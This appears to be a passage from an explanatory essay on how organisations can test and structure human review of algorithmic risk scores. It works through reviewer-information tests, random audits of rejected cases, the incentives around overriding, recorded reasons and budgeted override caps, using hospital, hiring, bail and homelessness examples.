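An organisation can check whether its own reviewers have useful information that the tool lacks. Suppose 100 patients all have the same risk score, and a doctor says she is worried about 40 of them. Later, 20 of the 100 come to harm. If eight of them are from the 40 she worried about and 12 are from the other 60, the rate is 20% in both groups and her worry adds nothing to the score. If 14 are from the 40 and six are from the other 60, the rates are 35% and 10%, so she must have noticed something that the score leaves out.

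Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, show how much a forecast can gain from such a judgement. Predicting 20% for every patient gives an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Predicting 35% for the patients who worry the doctor and 10% for the others lowers it to 0.145. The paper proves that the improvement is at least

4 × (covariance between judgement and outcome)²

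when the tool cannot tell the patients apart at all. The covariance here is the share of patients who both worried the doctor and came to harm, minus the share expected by chance, or 0.14 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.06. The guaranteed improvement is therefore 0.0144, just under the actual 0.015.

Patients with the same score may still differ in ways that a better model could use. To rule this out, Alur and colleagues first grouped emergency patients who matched on all nine facts behind the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. This split 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most of which were too small to be informative. They then used an algorithm to find larger groups within which no simple model could predict much. The algorithm sorted more than 5,000 possible combinations of facts into seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still helped to predict who would come to harm.

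In the X-ray task that Alur, Raghavan and Shah studied, the algorithms were better than people on average, but human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. A hospital could identify these patients in advance and ask for a doctor's opinion only on them.

A reviewer who passes this test may still make bad overrides, since she may also act on worthless hunches. The test requires outcomes for the people who were turned away, and it can mislead when the decision changes the outcome. If a worried doctor admits a patient and treatment prevents the harm, her worry will look mistaken.

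### Asking for a judgement before showing the output

For the test to work, reviewers must record their opinion before they see the output. This may also stop the output from influencing how they read the file. The experiments that Fogliato and colleagues cite give mixed evidence on whether recording an opinion first improves decisions. Everett and colleagues' trial doesn't settle the question, because its AI was usually right, and recording an opinion first should help most when the tool is wrong.

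If an early judgement adds two minutes to each file, 1,000 files will need another 33 hours. An organisation could save most of that time by asking for early judgements in only a random tenth of cases, which may be enough for the test. The most common problem is that busy reviewers enter a token answer and wait for the score. A manager can detect this if the first answers barely vary. Reviewers can also become attached to their first opinion and find reasons to dismiss good advice, as the caseworkers in Douglas County may have done.

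### Reviewing a sample of rejected cases

None of this helps people whose files never reach a reviewer. An organisation can estimate how many of them the tool has wrongly rejected by reviewing a random sample of their files in full. Federal inspectors used a random sample in this way to check Medicare Advantage insurers' denials.

Suppose a tool screens out 1,000 applicants in a month and the employer reviews a random 5%, or 50 people. At 20 minutes each, the review takes about 17 hours. The reviewers conclude that four of the 50 should have gone forward, an error rate of 8%. The best estimate for the other 950 is therefore 76 more mistakes (8% of 950).

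The estimate is very uncertain because the sample is so small. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 2% to 19%, so the remaining 950 could plausibly include about 20 to 185 mistakes. The employer can be fairly confident that it wrongly rejected more than the four people it found, but it can't tell whether the problem is small or serious.

Finding no mistakes would not prove the tool is safe either. If 57 of the 1,000 rejections were wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about one time in 20.

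Repeating the review every month makes the estimate more precise. After eight months, the employer will have checked 400 of 8,000 rejections. If 32 of those 400 were mistakes, the estimated error rate is still 8%, but the interval narrows to between about 5.5% and 11%. This assumes that neither the tool nor the applicants changed much.

Mistakes may be more common just below the cut-off, so the employer might want to check more people there. It must then allow for the uneven sampling. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 scored just below the cut-off, and the reviewers check 25 of them and 25 of the other 800. They find three mistakes in the first group and one in the second. The estimated total is

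200 × 3/25 + 800 × 1/25 = 24 + 32 = 56

Simply applying the overall rate of four in 50 would have given 80.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly approve one in 20 unsuitable applicants, they will report two or three errors in a sample of 50 rejected applicants even when the tool has made none. The employer should therefore mix in some applicants whom the tool accepted, hide the tool's decisions, and have two people judge each file separately. This costs more, but without it the employer can't tell whether the tool was wrong or the reviewer was too generous.

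The most likely failure is that the employer then invites the four applicants to interview and does nothing about the other rejected applicants. If three of the four had taken a career break, for example, someone should review every rejected applicant who had taken one.

### Time and permission to disagree

Reviewers need time to find a reason to disagree. Reviewing 1,000 outputs takes under six hours at 20 seconds each, but about 83 hours at five minutes each. Fogliato and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely more on automated advice. They think the hotline staff they studied may have done well because the staff had time to check the original records and had learned to read them before the tool was introduced. The researchers couldn't test these two explanations separately.

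Giving reviewers extra time is therefore unlikely to help if they see only the score and a short summary. It may also be less useful for new staff who have never worked without the tool. An organisation could have these staff decide some cases without the tool, but it would lose the tool's help in those cases.

Reviewers also need to know that a justified override will not count against them. Even without a formal penalty, following a tool can feel safer than departing from it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that this was partly because they reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation.

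The Allegheny County flag creates a similar imbalance, because staff need a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report but not to investigate it. This may be sensible when a missed case could lead to a child's death. But it also makes investigating easier than closing the report, even when an investigation would burden the family unnecessarily.

It would be fairer for supervisors to check a random sample of all decisions by the same standard, whether or not they match the output. Staff would still be accountable for their work, and Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias. This arrangement is most likely to fail when a manager tells staff they are free to disagree with the output but keeps a target that penalizes them for doing so, such as naviHealth's 1% target for lengths of stay.

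When removing penalties encourages people to override the algorithm, they will make more bad overrides as well as more good ones. The managers Hoffman and colleagues studied could override without penalty, and those who made the most overrides made worse hires.

### Reasons and explanations

If reviewers record why they disagreed, an organisation can learn which reasons lead to good overrides. An employer might find that overrides based on a work sample turned out well, while those based on "good fit" did not. Meehl proposed a similar count for experts who claim to have spotted an exception. The closest evidence that this could be useful comes from the bail study, in which the good and bad judges described different priorities. But those judges were answering a survey about their general approach, not recording their reasons in each case.

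Reviewers who must give reasons for their decisions soon learn which phrases satisfy their managers. A phrase like "Considered the whole file" can't be checked, so the form should require a particular fact and where the reviewer found it. If only overrides need a reason, the minute or two it takes to write one becomes a small penalty for disagreeing with the algorithm. The organisation can avoid this by also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements.

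The tool can also display reasons for its output, but Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggested that these don't reliably help people notice its mistakes. The Allegheny County tool displayed a score without explanation. Fogliato and colleagues think a list of the facts behind the score might have exposed the missing data. The list might equally have persuaded staff that they no longer needed to check the records.

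Some designers try to make reviewers think before accepting an output, for example by imposing a short delay or asking for the strongest evidence against it. Fogliato and colleagues describe the results of such measures as also mixed. These measures add little work to each case, but reviewers may get used to them and click through. An organisation can check for this by occasionally planting an obvious error and counting how many reviewers catch it.

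### Limits on the number of overrides

If most people override badly, an organisation may want to limit overrides. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that employers could restrict managers' discretion, particularly for managers who make many exceptions, but warn that this could demoralise staff and waste what good managers know.

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how someone should use a fixed number of overrides. In its model, a caseworker chooses which of two homeless households gets a place in better housing. The standard rule favours the household in greater need, but sometimes the other would benefit more. The caseworker should override the rule only if the extra benefit is larger than the expected value of saving the override for later.

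Suppose she has one override and two decisions left. An override would gain nothing in half of all decisions and an average of ten weeks of stable housing in the other half. Saving the override for the last decision is worth an expected 0.5 × 10 = 5 weeks, so she should use it now only if it would gain more than five. Measuring the gains in days would not change her decision, but a different distribution of gains could. If a few households would gain far more than the others, she should save her overrides for them, but if most gains are similar, she can use them early.

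Pokharel and colleagues compared this with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers overrode the standard rule more often in favour of a type of housing when places in it had recently become free. They also overrode it more on Mondays and early in the financial year, which could reflect staffing or when people asked for help. The researchers had to infer the rule from past decisions, and they did not test a cap on overrides.

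The model also assumes that the caseworker knows how much each household would gain. Most judges in the bail study evidently could not tell which defendants to treat as exceptions, and a cap of ten overrides a month would not have helped them choose the right ten. It would have reduced the harm they did, but also restricted the few judges who were better than the tool.

An organisation could let people with a good record make more overrides, but it would need a lot of data to do this fairly. If 12 of a manager's 20 overrides turned out well, her true success rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

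A cap on overrides also treats people differently depending on when they apply. A reviewer who has used her last override by the 20th of the month can no longer change an outcome, however strong the next applicant's case. To avoid this, the organisation could let her send further exceptions to a colleague who has overrides left. That colleague would need enough time to read the file, and the organisation would have to record how many exceptions were sent on and how they turned out.
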